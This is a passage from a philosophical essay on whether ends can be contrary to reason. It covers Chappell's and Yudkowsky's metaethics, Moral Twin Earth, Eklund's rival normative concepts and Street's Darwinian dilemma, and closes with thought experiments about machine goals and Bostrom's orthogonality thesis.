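In 2011, Chappell restated the theory in terms from the philosophy of language. As he reads it, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where the letters stand for goods such as life and happiness. The word has that meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would desire them after some idealised reflection. The desires determine what the word stands for without being part of what it stands for. A metal bar in Paris once fixed the length of the metre in the same way. Heating the bar would have made it longer, but it would not have changed the length of a metre. Likewise, if Chappell had the desires of a serial killer, murder would still be wrong, but he would speak a slightly different language in which the sentence "Murder is right" was true.

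He sees several advantages in this theory. It avoids the result that people could make an act right by getting themselves to want it, which would follow if "right" simply meant "what I want". It also fits ordinary moral talk better, since someone who calls kindness right is normally thinking about kindness, not her own desires. And it requires nothing beyond the natural world, though Chappell thinks a naturalist would do better to say that moral claims are all false.

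Chappell still rejects the theory, mainly because it leaves no room for people to disagree about the most basic questions of value. He thinks two people can share the concept of a normative reason and still disagree fundamentally about which facts give us reasons. He also objects that the theory makes it too easy for a person to know that her fundamental values are right, since she can work this out from how the word gets its meaning. More generally, he thinks preferences should not settle what is right, even indirectly.

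Defenders reply that people often don't know what their fundamental values are. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 in response to an earlier version of Chappell's objection, in which Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. He argued that Bob can easily be mistaken about what his own values imply. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or his Christian upbringing may still influence him although he no longer thinks it should. If his fundamental values are similar enough to Sally's, they are working on the same problem, like two people multiplying the same large numbers, and one of them has made an error.

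This is a good account of many moral arguments, but it doesn't allow anyone to ask whether their own fundamental values are wrong. Suppose a Babyeater who understands his values perfectly wonders whether they are monstrous. If he is using his own language, the theory implies that they are not, and that he can know this without further inquiry. Chappell can say that the Babyeater's question is a real one, and that the answer might dismay him.

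Yudkowsky later declined to describe his view as being about how words refer to things. He says he cares about fairness, not the word "fair". If three people find a pie and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it, he holds that a third each is fair, whatever Zaire calls "fair". This does not answer Chappell, because Yudkowsky accepts that people who attach different standards to "fair" simply want different things and are not disagreeing about a common subject.

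### A prediction or a definition

Chappell's critic in the 2011 discussion made a similar complaint about his word "unreasonable". The critic took it to be either a prediction about how the aliens would behave or a redefinition of "reasonable" to include sharing human morals. The redefinition would have defeated Chappell's argument against Yudkowsky, who could agree that all agents who are reasonable in that sense share moral standards.

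Chappell called this a false dichotomy, and said that someone who could not make sense of a substantive question that observation doesn't settle might have fallen victim to scientism. An example would have been more helpful than the accusation. When we call the man who thinks that the earth is flat unreasonable, we mean that his evidence does not support his belief. We aren't predicting that he will fail at anything, since he may run a thriving shop, and we aren't defining "reasonable" as "believing that the earth is round". The critic's two readings leave out this kind of criticism, so they can't be the only things that "unreasonable" could mean. It doesn't follow that we can criticise ends in this way too, but the critic needs an argument to show that we can't.

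Another participant asked Chappell how a disagreement that nobody could resolve, even in principle, differs from talking past each other. Chappell had described Bob, who opposes abortion, and Jane, who is in favour of it, and no further information would change either of their minds. Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that they don't really disagree. Chappell thinks they do, because each is trying to judge by an external standard. He adds that an alien could have the same aim and radically different ideas about what meets the standard, although he doesn't claim that every intelligent creature has such an aim.

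Chappell is surely right that being unable to settle a question doesn't make it two questions. Historians could argue forever about what Julius Caesar ate on the morning he died, because the evidence is gone. But Caesar ate something or he didn't, so we can see what the historians disagree about. Chappell's critics doubt that there is anything similar for Bob and Jane to be right or wrong about. He accepts that if there is no standard outside Bob and Jane, there are no normative facts as he understands them. So he can use the example to show that people like Bob and Jane speak as if there were such a standard, but not to prove that one exists.

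Denying that the two sides disagree is awkward. A commenter in the 2010 discussion imagined someone saying that Spaniards have no view about morality, because morality is about protecting freedoms and *ética* is about honouring family duties. This is absurd, since *ética* is just the Spanish word for ethics. In the commenter's next example, a defender of slavery says that abolitionists do not contradict him about morality and are only talking about abolitionism.

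Yudkowsky would not accept either speech. In 2008 he warned against telling other humans that there is nothing to argue about. He thought people should reserve that response for things like a machine that wants only paperclips. Humans have a great deal in common, and he thinks many would agree if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. But on this view, whether an abolitionist contradicted a slaveholder depends on whether that slaveholder would ever have been persuaded. If nothing would have persuaded him, her claim that slavery was wrong and his claim that it was right could both have been true. Most of us would think that the harder he was to persuade, the more deeply they disagreed.

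### Moral Twin Earth

The Pebblesorters apply their word for "correct" to prime heaps, and they also use it to decide what to do and to criticise one another. Yudkowsky translates the word by what it applies to, while Chappell would pay more attention to how they use it. In 1991, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, that supports Chappell's approach.

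Horgan and Timmons adapted their Moral Twin Earth example from Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local says "No, it isn't", both are right, because they mean different things by "water". Moral Twin Earth applies the same idea to moral words. Suppose that when people on Earth call acts right, they are ultimately tracking which acts have the best consequences. The people of Moral Twin Earth are tracking which acts obey certain rules, perhaps because they are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are. But they use "right" just as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame each other. We tell them that it is right to break a promise to prevent a disaster, and they tell us that it is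 not. Horgan and Timmons think that this would strike us as a real disagreement about what is right, and that nobody would attribute it to a bad translation.

They were arguing against realists who hold that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, as "water" refers to whatever is in the rivers. But Yudkowsky's theory seems to have the same implication, because the two planets would have different lists. The Babyeaters seem to be another example. If they agonise over whether one of their words applies to an act, and are ashamed when they fall short of it, a sensible translator will translate that word as "good", and their claim that eating children is good will contradict our claim that it isn't.

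In the story, the Babyeaters' word for "good" means to eat children, which suggests that the two sides are talking past each other. But if that were all the word meant, no Babyeater could wonder whether eating children was good, just as we can't wonder whether bachelors are unmarried. If a heretic asked that question and the others understood him well enough to be outraged, the word would have to mean more to them than eating children.

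Defenders of speaker-relative meaning can reply that these intuitions are poor evidence, as Janice Dowell argued in 2016. Competent English speakers know a lot about what English words mean, but this gives them no special insight into how to translate the language of an imaginary planet. Dowell's argument is a reason to be less confident about Moral Twin Earth and the Babyeaters, but it hardly applies to Bob and Jane, who both speak English.

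Another reply, defended by David Plunkett and Tim Sundell in 2013, is that people can disagree even if they mean different things by their words. Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto was a planet could agree about its size and orbit and still have a real dispute about how to use the word "planet". When a human and a Babyeater argue about what is "right", each may be pressing for a different use of a word that influences what people do. More obviously, one wants the children saved and the other wants them eaten. Chappell complained that Yudkowsky's theory leaves out a disagreement in judgement, in which at least one side is mistaken. He never denied that it could allow for a clash of wants. When we imagine Moral Twin Earth, it is hard to tell which of these we are noticing, so the example supports Chappell but doesn't settle the matter.

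Those who hold that the disagreement is real must also explain how both sides can be talking about the same thing. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, describes a dispute in which Jane says that the death penalty is sometimes morally permissible and John says that it never is. Realists hold that both are talking about the same property. Horn argues that when a disagreement is fundamental, we have excellent reason to doubt this. If Jane and John apply "permissible" differently, and no fact or argument would bring them to agree, something else has to connect their uses of the word to a single property. Chappell can say that each of them aims at a standard outside themselves, but this helps only if both aim at the same standard.

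### A rival to the concept of a reason

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund raises a harder problem by supposing that the two sides do mean different things. His *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) restates it using the idea of a concept's normative role, roughly the part it plays in guiding what people do. Suppose the Babyeaters have a concept that guides their actions exactly as "reason" guides ours, but applies to different facts. Eklund marks such rival concepts with an asterisk, but we can call this one "schmeason". The children's terror is a reason not to eat them, but suppose it is also a schmeason to eat them. We could know what there is reason to do, and the Babyeaters could know what there is schmeason to do, so they could go on eating children without either side believing anything false.

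Chappell could win the argument about Bob and Jane and still face this problem. In one sense, his claim about the aliens still stands, because if there is no reason to want babies eaten, discovering a schmeason doesn't create one. But the Babyeater can now agree with everything Chappell says and add that the human wish to save children is contrary to schmeason. This result is close to Yudkowsky's, and reaching it doesn't require assuming that reasons depend on anyone's desires. Facts about reasons and facts about schmeasons could both hold whatever anybody thinks.

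Most people who call the Babyeater unreasonable also want to say that he is living by the wrong concept. An "ardent realist", in Eklund's terms, thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others, and Eklund argues that this view is very hard to state. We can say that there is reason to live by reasons, but the Babyeaters can reply that there is schmeason to live by schmeasons. If we say that our concept is better, they have their own counterpart of "better". McPherson (2018) discusses this problem in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, and Eklund has adopted his phrase for it, "alarming symmetry".

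According to a review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Eklund thinks that we change the subject if we try to settle the dispute by appealing to the basic structure of the world instead of to a value. Some metaphysicians think that certain concepts fit this structure better than others, as "electron" does better than "electron or teapot". But one property could be more fundamental than another and matter less to what we should do. If we told a Babyeater that "reason" fits the structure better than "schmeason", he could ask why he should care, and we would have to use one of the disputed concepts to answer him. Our concept might be privileged in some way that nobody can express, but Eklund calls this suggestion rather desperate.

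He has more hope for the idea that schmeasons are impossible. Maybe any concept that guides action exactly as "reason" does must apply to the same things. The Babyeaters would then be making false claims about reasons, which is what Chappell needs. But it is mysterious how a concept's role in moving people to act could determine what it applies to. The Babyeaters might also have no exact counterpart of "reason", only concepts slightly different from ours that together still lead them to eat children.

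In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund adds the example of a capricious god who decrees that every concept with the same role as "right" will apply to the same acts. The decree would rule out rivals, but it wouldn't show that there was anything to be said for those acts. McPherson argues that tying a concept's role to what it applies to does nothing to secure ardent realism. Eklund finds some force in this objection. If he makes up a song and nobody else ever sings it, his performance is trivially the best there has been, but that doesn't show he sings well. He still thinks the ardent realist has to rule out rivals, even if doing so is not enough.

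Other philosophers have hoped that expressivism would help. On this view, moral judgements express something like approval or a plan and do not primarily describe the world. Eklund replies that any solution available to expressivists is available to everyone else too. One might doubt that expressivism offers any special help, since the Babyeater's judgements express his attitudes just as ours express our own.

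*Against Schmought* (2021) starts instead from what it takes to have a concept like "ought". It argues that having and applying some normative concepts involves commitments that rationally rule out tolerating the possibility of rivals. This has some appeal, since someone who sincerely thinks she has decisive reason to save a child can't comfortably add that it would be just as good to go by schmeasons. So perhaps we needn't be shaken by the Babyeaters' concept. But if their concept brings similar commitments, they can't rationally tolerate ours either, and we are no closer to showing that they should change.

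So it seems we can favour our own concept only by using it, or one like it. This is circular, but some circularity of this kind doesn't worry us much. In *No License To Be Human*, Yudkowsky imagines Anti-Inductors, who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their method always fails. When asked why they trust it, they say that it has never worked before, which by their standards is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time. We can't prove them wrong without relying on past experience, which is what is in dispute. Yet few people conclude that learning from experience is merely our custom. Yudkowsky says flatly that the Anti-Inductors are wrong and he is right. One of his readers asked whether "wrong" meant anything more here than failing to meet our standards, as it seemed to when he talked about the Pebblesorters.

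That is a good question for anyone who thinks the symmetry undermines only the criticism of ends. If we can't call the Babyeater unreasonable because he has a rival concept of a reason, it is hard to see how we can call the Anti-Inductors unreasonable, since they could have a rival concept of evidence. So anyone who is confident that the Anti-Inductors are unreasonable can't object to the charge against the Babyeater just because it relies on our own concept of a reason. But the comparison doesn't give the ardent realist what he wants, because it doesn't explain what makes our concepts the right ones in either case. Eklund suspects that there may be no further question about which concepts are right. If he is correct, we can still truly say that the Babyeater's desire is contrary to reason, provided there are facts about reasons at all, but we can't add that our concept is the right one and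 his is not.

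## Whether there are such facts about reasons, and how anyone could know them

Error theorists about reasons deny that there are any such facts. Suppose someone says that the children's terror is a reason for the Babyeater not to eat them, whatever the Babyeater wants. Error theorists accept that she is trying to state a fact, but they think her claim is false, like seventeenth-century accusations of witchcraft. Those accusations were meaningful claims, not mere expressions of dislike, but they were false because nobody had magical powers.

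J. L. Mackie argued for this view of morality in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought ordinary moral claims are meant to describe requirements that are as much a part of the world as cliffs, yet apply to people regardless of what they want. A cliff can kill a man who doesn't care about his life, but it doesn't require him to step back. Mackie argued that such requirements would be utterly unlike anything else we have grounds to believe in, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them.

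Later error theorists disagree about how much this argument rules out. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), rejects moral reasons but accepts reasons that depend on a person's ends. On his view, a Babyeater who loves astronomy has a reason to clean his telescope but may have none to spare a child. Jonas Olson (2014) objects to facts that count in favour of something when neither anyone's desires nor the rules of a practice such as chess can explain why they do. Bart Streumer (2017) thinks all normative judgements are false, including judgements about what to believe. He adds that nobody can really believe this, which he thinks explains why his arguments convince so few people.

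If the error theorists are right, no end is contrary to reason, including the Babyeater's. This doesn't vindicate him, since he thinks eating children is good, and Mackie would say that belief is false too. An error theorist can still hate what the Babyeater does and try to stop him.

Being unlike other things is not by itself a decisive objection to facts about reasons. Numbers have no location and don't cause anything, but few people conclude that there is no prime number between 10 and 12. Mackie's followers can reply that physicists need numbers to explain what happens, whereas we can explain everything the Babyeater does without supposing that he has a reason to stop. Their opponents think that accepting only what we need to explain what happens would also rule out something that error theorists seem to rely on.

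### Reasons to believe

Terence Cuneo argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that reasons for belief are just as strange as moral reasons. Fossils count in favour of believing that dinosaurs existed, even for someone who would rather not believe it, yet nobody has ever observed this relation of "counting in favour". If we reject moral reasons for being too strange, we should reject reasons for belief as well, and then nobody has any reason to believe anything, including error theory. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument.

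Error theory could still be true, just as there could be an even number of stars although nobody has any reason to think so. But it is awkward to offer people an argument while denying that it gives them any reason to accept the conclusion. Streumer accepts that there is no reason to believe his theory. Olson replies that an argument can show something is true without giving anyone the kind of reason he rejects.

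The reader who objected to Chappell's demand for unity among desires took a similar line, but he thought it put him in the same position as a friend of his who refuses to assume even that logic works. He couldn't refute her, because any argument he gave would use logic. He likewise refused to make the assumptions that would let him argue with Chappell about objective morality. He was willing to assume that logic works and that his senses are sometimes accurate, since he couldn't think or get through the day otherwise. But he could live well without objective moral laws, and he said that each one he accepted would make his picture of the world more complicated and so more likely to be false.

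Chappell asked the reader whether he held that one *ought* to believe simpler hypotheses. If so, he already accepted one kind of "ought", and accepting practical ones too would be only a small further step. He could then stop denying that torturing babies is worse than feeding them. The reader answered that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that this is not a claim about what anyone ought to do. He cheerfully said it was just an assumption he had pulled out of nowhere, but without it he would have infinitely many explanations of everything and no way to choose between them.

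A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out a distinction that helps here. When we call a fact a reason to believe something, we might mean either of two things:

- The fact makes the belief more likely to be true.
- Because the fact makes the belief more likely to be true, it is a reason to hold the belief.

Chappell's reader accepts claims of the first kind but not of the second. This seems consistent, though it may leave him with less than he wants, since he can say that Chappell's view is probably false but not that Chappell is unreasonable to hold it.

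It is also unclear what he means by "likely". We can support the claim that a die is unlikely to land on six by pointing to how often dice do so, but we can't count how many universes have simple laws. If "likely" means that the evidence supports simple laws, he seems to be talking about reasons again. If it refers only to a way of assigning numbers to hypotheses, someone else could consistently assign higher numbers to complicated ones. He defends his choice by saying that it lets him do things like design planes that fly. But these are benefits of making the assumption, rather like a demon's reward for wanting babies eaten, and he admits that they are not a valid argument for its truth.

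A better way to resist Cuneo is to accept reasons for belief but deny that desires are similar. According to the handout, Street suggests that having beliefs involves treating evidence as a reason. In her example, Ben says there is intelligent life on the moon because he finds the idea amusing, and he regards the lack of water there as irrelevant. She thinks he is not mistaken about his reasons, because he does not really believe there is life on the moon. The handout's objection is that Ben can still have a genuine belief about whether evidence is a reason for belief, and that this belief can be wrong. The objection seems right, but belief and desire still differ. Someone who ignored all evidence would have no beliefs, but the Babyeater plainly has desires despite ignoring the children's terror.

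Cuneo's argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who says that reasons independent of our desires are too strange to exist. But it does not show that there are such reasons for or against desires. Chappell's reader said that he would quite like to call torturing babies objectively worse than feeding them, but that his "alien friend who likes eating babies" would chide him for it. The alien would be just as sure of his own view, so even if there are facts about reasons, we need to explain how we could know them and he could be mistaken about them.

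### The Darwinian Dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that we could not know such facts if they were independent of our attitudes. By "realism" she means the view that some truths about value and reasons hold whatever we value now or would value after reflection. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
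2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, or that it did.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our values are probably mistaken, unless we have been incredibly lucky.
4. If it did, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could detect truths about value, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists therefore have no acceptable account of how we came to know what is valuable.

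Street supports the first step by pointing to values that people hold almost everywhere, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they have reason to return a favour. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that grooming calls for something in return. Street thinks that our ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies to feel that something was called for, rather than beliefs such as that one ought to repay favours, and that our considered beliefs grew out of these tendencies. She asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel that the situation demanded killing infants that were not their own, and the mothers would soon mate with the killers. Our considered beliefs about killing infants would then presumably have been very different.

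Yudkowsky's aliens go further than lions, because they eat their own young and call it good. Selection can explain this too. Eating some of the children in the pens helped their tribes, and over many generations the practice came to seem as obviously good to the adults as it seems bad to us. The strength of our feelings can't settle which species is right, since selection would have produced strong feelings in both.

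Suppose selection had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but we would have no reason to expect it. One might reply that we can correct our course by thinking. Street accepts that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but we have to judge each value by others, and selection influenced those too. A Babyeater who reflected carefully might decide that his tribe was too harsh on parents who hesitate, without ever doubting the practice itself.

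Alternatively, we can say that selection led us towards the truth. Parfit suggested that human beings may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as giraffes were for their long necks. Street thinks there is a better explanation. She compares the judgement that we should help our children to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and to a Venus flytrap snapping shut on an insect. In her view, the judgement is useful because it leads us to act in ways that leave more descendants, and it does not have to be true to have this effect.

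This explanation is simpler than Parfit's, because it refers only to what people did and not to independent truths about value. It is also clearer. An animal that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but it is hard to see why detecting facts about reasons would have been more useful than detecting very low-frequency radio waves, which most animals do well without. Street's explanation also covers values that many of us now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. Selection could easily have favoured this tendency, but a realist who thinks it mistaken can't say that our ancestors had it because they noticed it was right.

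The Babyeaters make Street's case more vivid. If evolution gave humans the ability to detect reasons, either it failed to give the same ability to a species that can build starships, or the aliens have it and somehow misjudge what they have reason to do to their own children. She can explain both species the same way, since each values what helped its ancestors leave descendants.

Knowledge of reasons might be a by-product of some other ability, as astrophysics is. Street replies that astrophysics extends simpler abilities, such as tracking moving objects, that helped our ancestors because they were accurate. If there was a simpler ability to detect reasons, we still need to explain why it was useful. Otherwise, she argues, such a specialised ability would be about as likely to appear by accident as a human eye.

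Artiga (2015) disputes this part of the argument in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, claiming that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Others try to do without tracking. Scanlon, for example, holds that truth works differently in different domains, so claims about reasons do not need the sort of support that claims about planets do. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that this "relaxed" realism avoids the dilemma as Street stated it, but argues that it faces a new version of it.

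### Starting from survival

David Enoch suggested in 2010 that a realist can explain why the values produced by selection roughly match the truth about value, without supposing that our ancestors could detect that truth. Selection tends to make creatures value what helps them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, selection will therefore lead them to value things that really are somewhat good.

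An obvious objection is that this assumes a truth about value to explain how we know truths about value. Enoch replies that he is trying to explain a correlation, not to convince someone who doubts everything, and we often explain one fact by assuming another. The assumption is also weak, since it leaves open whether survival is always good and whether anything matters more.

But it does little to show that we are more reliable than the Babyeaters. Eating children helped their tribes survive, so by Enoch's standard they too came to value something connected with a real good. He can say that they confused a means with an end, since they wanted to keep eating children even when hunger no longer required it. But adoptive parents also care for a child when doing so does nothing for their own descendants, and we don't usually call that a confusion. To distinguish love from baby-eating, we need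 a richer assumption, such as that suffering is bad whoever suffers, and that already includes most of what we were trying to defend.

### What pain is like

Perhaps we know the badness of pain more directly. Street considers this the realist's most tempting case, and concentrates on whether someone's pain gives that person a reason to stop it. She asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the person feeling it doesn't mind it. If it can, then a patient whose drugs make him enjoy the sensation of his broken leg can still be in pain, but it's hard to believe that the sensation gives him a reason to get rid of it. If a pain has to be something the person minds, then its badness depends partly on that person's attitude, which realists are supposed to deny.

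Parfit already accepted that agony is bad because the person who has it intensely dislikes it, but he denied that she needs some further desire in order to have a reason to avoid it. This part of Street's argument doesn't undermine Chappell's claim about the Babyeater either, because he can allow that the badness of the children's pain depends on the children's attitudes, as long as it doesn't depend on the Babyeater's. But Street can still ask how selection could have enabled us to know that one creature's dislike gives another creature a reason.

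Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to answer a question like this in 2012 by defending a principle from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that each of us should regard anyone else's good as much as our own. They argued that natural selection can't explain why people believe this, because the belief would have led our ancestors to give time and food to strangers. They thought it more likely that we evolved to reason because reasoning solved other problems, and then reached the principle by reasoning. Guy Kahane objected that we also need to know what is good for people, and that our belief that pain is bad for us is one of the easiest to explain by evolution. If we give up that belief, Sidgwick's principle still requires us to promote everyone's good, but we don't know what that good is.

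In the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2017), Ben Bramble replied that the belief that pain is bad for whoever feels it may be among the hardest to explain away. An animal that already hates pain gains little by also believing that pain is bad for it, so we need to explain the hatred. Bramble suggests that animals may have hated pain before injuries caused it. Animals that happened to feel pain when injured would then have avoided injury better, but only because they already hated pain. If so, selection did not create the hatred, and the animals may have hated pain because it really was bad for them.

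Bramble admits that animals could have evolved to hate pain as they evolved to feel it when injured. He replies that injuries could then have caused any feeling, as long as animals evolved to hate it, whereas pain seems by its nature to deserve our hatred. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a creature that had evolved to hate some other feeling might think that feeling deserved hatred by its nature too. His account of early animals is also speculative, though so is some of Street's.

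If Bramble, de Lazari-Radek and Singer are all correct, then, unlike on the other replies, a Babyeater could come to know that he is wrong without sharing our history, because he has felt pain and can reason. But this depends mostly on Sidgwick's principle, since I can know that my own pain is bad for me without knowing that yours gives me a reason. Street could say that we reached the principle by extending a concern for family and friends that selection did favour. A Babyeater has no such concern for the children he eats, or has learned to override it, so his reasoning might lead him to a different conclusion.

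### Good starting points without a neutral proof

In *Knowing What Matters* (2012), Chappell argues that Parfit conceded too much to sceptical arguments like Street's. Chappell and Parfit both grant that facts about reasons don't cause our beliefs, and that consistent creatures could have radically different values. Chappell imagines aliens who sincerely think that pain is good and find it bizarre that we deny it. But Parfit also conceded that it would count strongly against our normative beliefs if evolution had produced most of them, and he argued that it had not. Chappell thinks this was a mistake, because if evolution didn't produce them, some other natural cause did. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) adds that Parfit's approach makes realism depend on what scientists happen to discover. Street herself says that any good scientific explanation of our values, Darwinian or not,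 raises the same problem.

Chappell rejects the demand to show that our values are reliable without relying on any of them. Parfit compared this demand to a despot's order to prove that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We couldn't do it, but the clock might still be right. The task is easier if we can use our own judgement. We would think well of a species that was sympathetic and altruistic, whatever had made it that way. We can also see why social animals that care for their young for a long time might develop sympathy. Judged in this way, our values seem roughly right, despite our many faults.

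Street replies that this is like insisting that you have won the New York Lottery without checking your ticket. With so many consistent sets of values, it would be extraordinary if ours happened to be correct. Chappell says the comparison fails because we know how a lottery works. The draw gives each ticket the same chance, so anyone confident about one ticket is ignoring the odds. But no draw settled whether pain is bad, so we can say how likely that is only by using our judgement about such things. Chappell thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good.

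He also distinguishes two kinds of luck. Someone may be lucky to have been born with good eyesight, but when she reads a distant sign correctly, she isn't making a lucky guess. Chappell thinks the same is true of a person with good starting points. She is lucky not to have a mind that values pain, but given the mind she has, it is no accident that she gets the right answer. He calls such a mind "fitting" and says it would also learn from experience, which the Anti-Inductors fail to do.

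But a Babyeater philosopher could write the same paper. He could study human beings, find that they let almost all their children live, and conclude that evolution had led them astray. He could say that no draw settled whether eating children is good and that he finds it overwhelmingly likely to be good, and he could feel thankful that he wasn't born human. Chappell accepts that mistaken views may have the same structure as his own, and says that they are "just wrong on the substance".

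This is stronger than it sounds. A dreamer may be sure she is awake and defend that belief just as a waking person would, but it doesn't follow that waking people never know they are awake. Similarly, the Babyeater's ability to copy Chappell's defence doesn't show that Chappell lacks knowledge.

But a waking person can also explain why she is better placed than the dreamer. Her eyes are open, and the room affects what she sees. Chappell can't say anything similar, because in his view facts about reasons affect neither species. He can say that evolution gave us sympathy for children, that it gave the Babyeaters much less, and that sympathy is the right response. This explains our reliability only to someone who already agrees about sympathy. Chappell doesn't claim to do more. He says all we can do is make our beliefs fit together as plausibly as we can and hope for the best.

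So his argument lets someone who is already confident that the Babyeater is unreasonable stay confident after learning about evolution, but it doesn't help someone who is undecided. Street's constructivism avoids the coincidence, but many people will find what it implies about the coherent Babyeater harder to believe than that humans were lucky in their starting points.

### How philosophers divide

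Philosophers who have studied these arguments still disagree. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report on the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to a reader's comment at Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, 62.1 per cent of respondents supported moral realism. In the previous survey, of 931 philosophers in 2009, 56.4 per cent supported moral realism and 27.7 per cent supported anti-realism, according to *Biggest ever survey of philosophers results* (2013). The rise need not mean that many people changed their minds, since the later survey covered a broader group.

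The 62.1 per cent may not all agree with Chappell, because someone can believe in objective moral standards and still think, like Ventham, that these standards don't give reasons to everyone. Philosophers also use "realism" in different ways. Street classes a view as anti-realist if it makes what is good for a person depend on what she would want with full information, but some defenders of such views call themselves realists. Conversely, someone who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes can sincerely call the Babyeater unreasonable.

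The question about practical reason in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, with the choices "Kantian, Humean, or Aristotelian", doesn't match the dispute about the Babyeater either, though it sounds more relevant. Kantians and Aristotelians can both think that his end is contrary to reason, but a Kantian may say that he contradicts himself and an Aristotelian that he has failed to see what is good. Chappell agrees that the end is contrary to reason without accepting either explanation. Even a Humean might follow Smith and hope to show that a fully rational Babyeater would want to leave the children alone.

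Disagreement among experts should make us less confident. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay addressed to members of the online forum LessWrong, criticises them for being extremely sure that realism is false when so many philosophers accept it. Realists should be less confident too, since a large minority of philosophers reject their view. The essay also treats the realist majority as evidence for realism. It may be some evidence, but philosophers read the same books and teach one another, so their opinions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

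Chappell's paper doesn't show that we can ignore the disagreement between Street and Parfit. He argues that meeting a real pro-pain alien should trouble us no more than imagining one. If neither of us has made an error in reasoning, we simply have different starting points, which we already knew was possible. He contrasts this with two thermometers that give different readings, which is evidence that at least one is faulty. But his argument about the alien concerns ideal reasoners who are certain that they have made no mistake. Street and Parfit shared most of their starting points and methods, and the arguments between them are long and difficult, so either could easily have made an error. Their disagreement is therefore more like the thermometer case, and is evidence that at least one of them was mistaken.

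How much confidence we should lose depends on which claim we are considering. Street, Parfit and Mackie would all have wanted the children saved, so their disagreement gives us no reason to doubt that we should want this. They disagree about whether a creature who wants the opposite must be missing a reason. The claim that he must be also rests on several assumptions that might be wrong, including that there are reasons of this kind, that they apply to desires, and that our own starting points are good. We may be right to think he is missing a reason, but we should be less confident of that than we are that the children are suffering.

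## What the verdict does and does not let one conclude

Chappell did not claim that reasoning would get rid of a goal that is contrary to reason. In the 2011 discussion he denied that all agents would eventually share our values, and added that an agent could be intelligent without having concepts such as "ought" and "reason" at all.

This is consistent with his claim that all fully reasonable agents share moral standards. We can't infer from that claim how many intelligent agents are fully reasonable, just as we can't infer how many doctors are good from the fact that all good doctors wash their hands. If starships arrived tomorrow, we could infer that their builders understood physics, but not that they would spare our children.

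### The missing Fibonacci number

Suppose a machine is the agent that wants to write the Fibonacci numbers on the Moon but leave out the 137th. (Each Fibonacci number after the first two is the sum of the two before it.) An engineer radios it to say that the omission is arbitrary. The machine may follow her argument and agree that nothing sets the 137th number apart from its neighbours. The missing number has only 29 digits, so adding it would take little extra work. But the machine wants a list without that number, so it would count a complete list as a failure, and listening to the engineer takes time it could spend writing.

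She might do better with a threat or a bribe. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. A more powerful machine orders it to start caring about ecosystems instead. The powerful machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses, but will make and maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The first machine calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

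The threat changes what the machine wants without showing it anything good about ecosystems. Like the demon's reward for wanting babies eaten, it is a reason of the wrong kind. Someone could use the same method to make a machine that cares about ecosystems want paperclips instead. So an agent can lose an unreasonable goal without seeing what was wrong with it.

The participant who invented this agent asked Chappell what use his concept of rationality was if the agent could dismiss it. Chappell answered with his distinction between criticising an agent as irrational and describing how well it serves its goals. With that distinction, we can say without contradiction that the Fibonacci machine is maximising expected utility and that what it is doing is crazy. Even telling a gambler that his bet has a low expected utility is a criticism only if the speaker assumes that people should maximise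 expected utility, and that assumption doesn't describe the gambler.

Chappell's answer explains what the word means better than it explains why the word is useful. But a criticism can be useful to people other than its target. Before the launch, the engineer can ask whether the omission, or the whole project, is worth wanting, and change the design. A man who notices that he wants his rival to suffer can ask the same question about his own desire. Sometimes the answer will change what he wants, because he cares whether his goals are worth having. The Fibonacci machine doesn't care about that, so the criticism gives it no motive to change.

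### Intelligence without reason

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends his orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal (what this literature has called an end). A very intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

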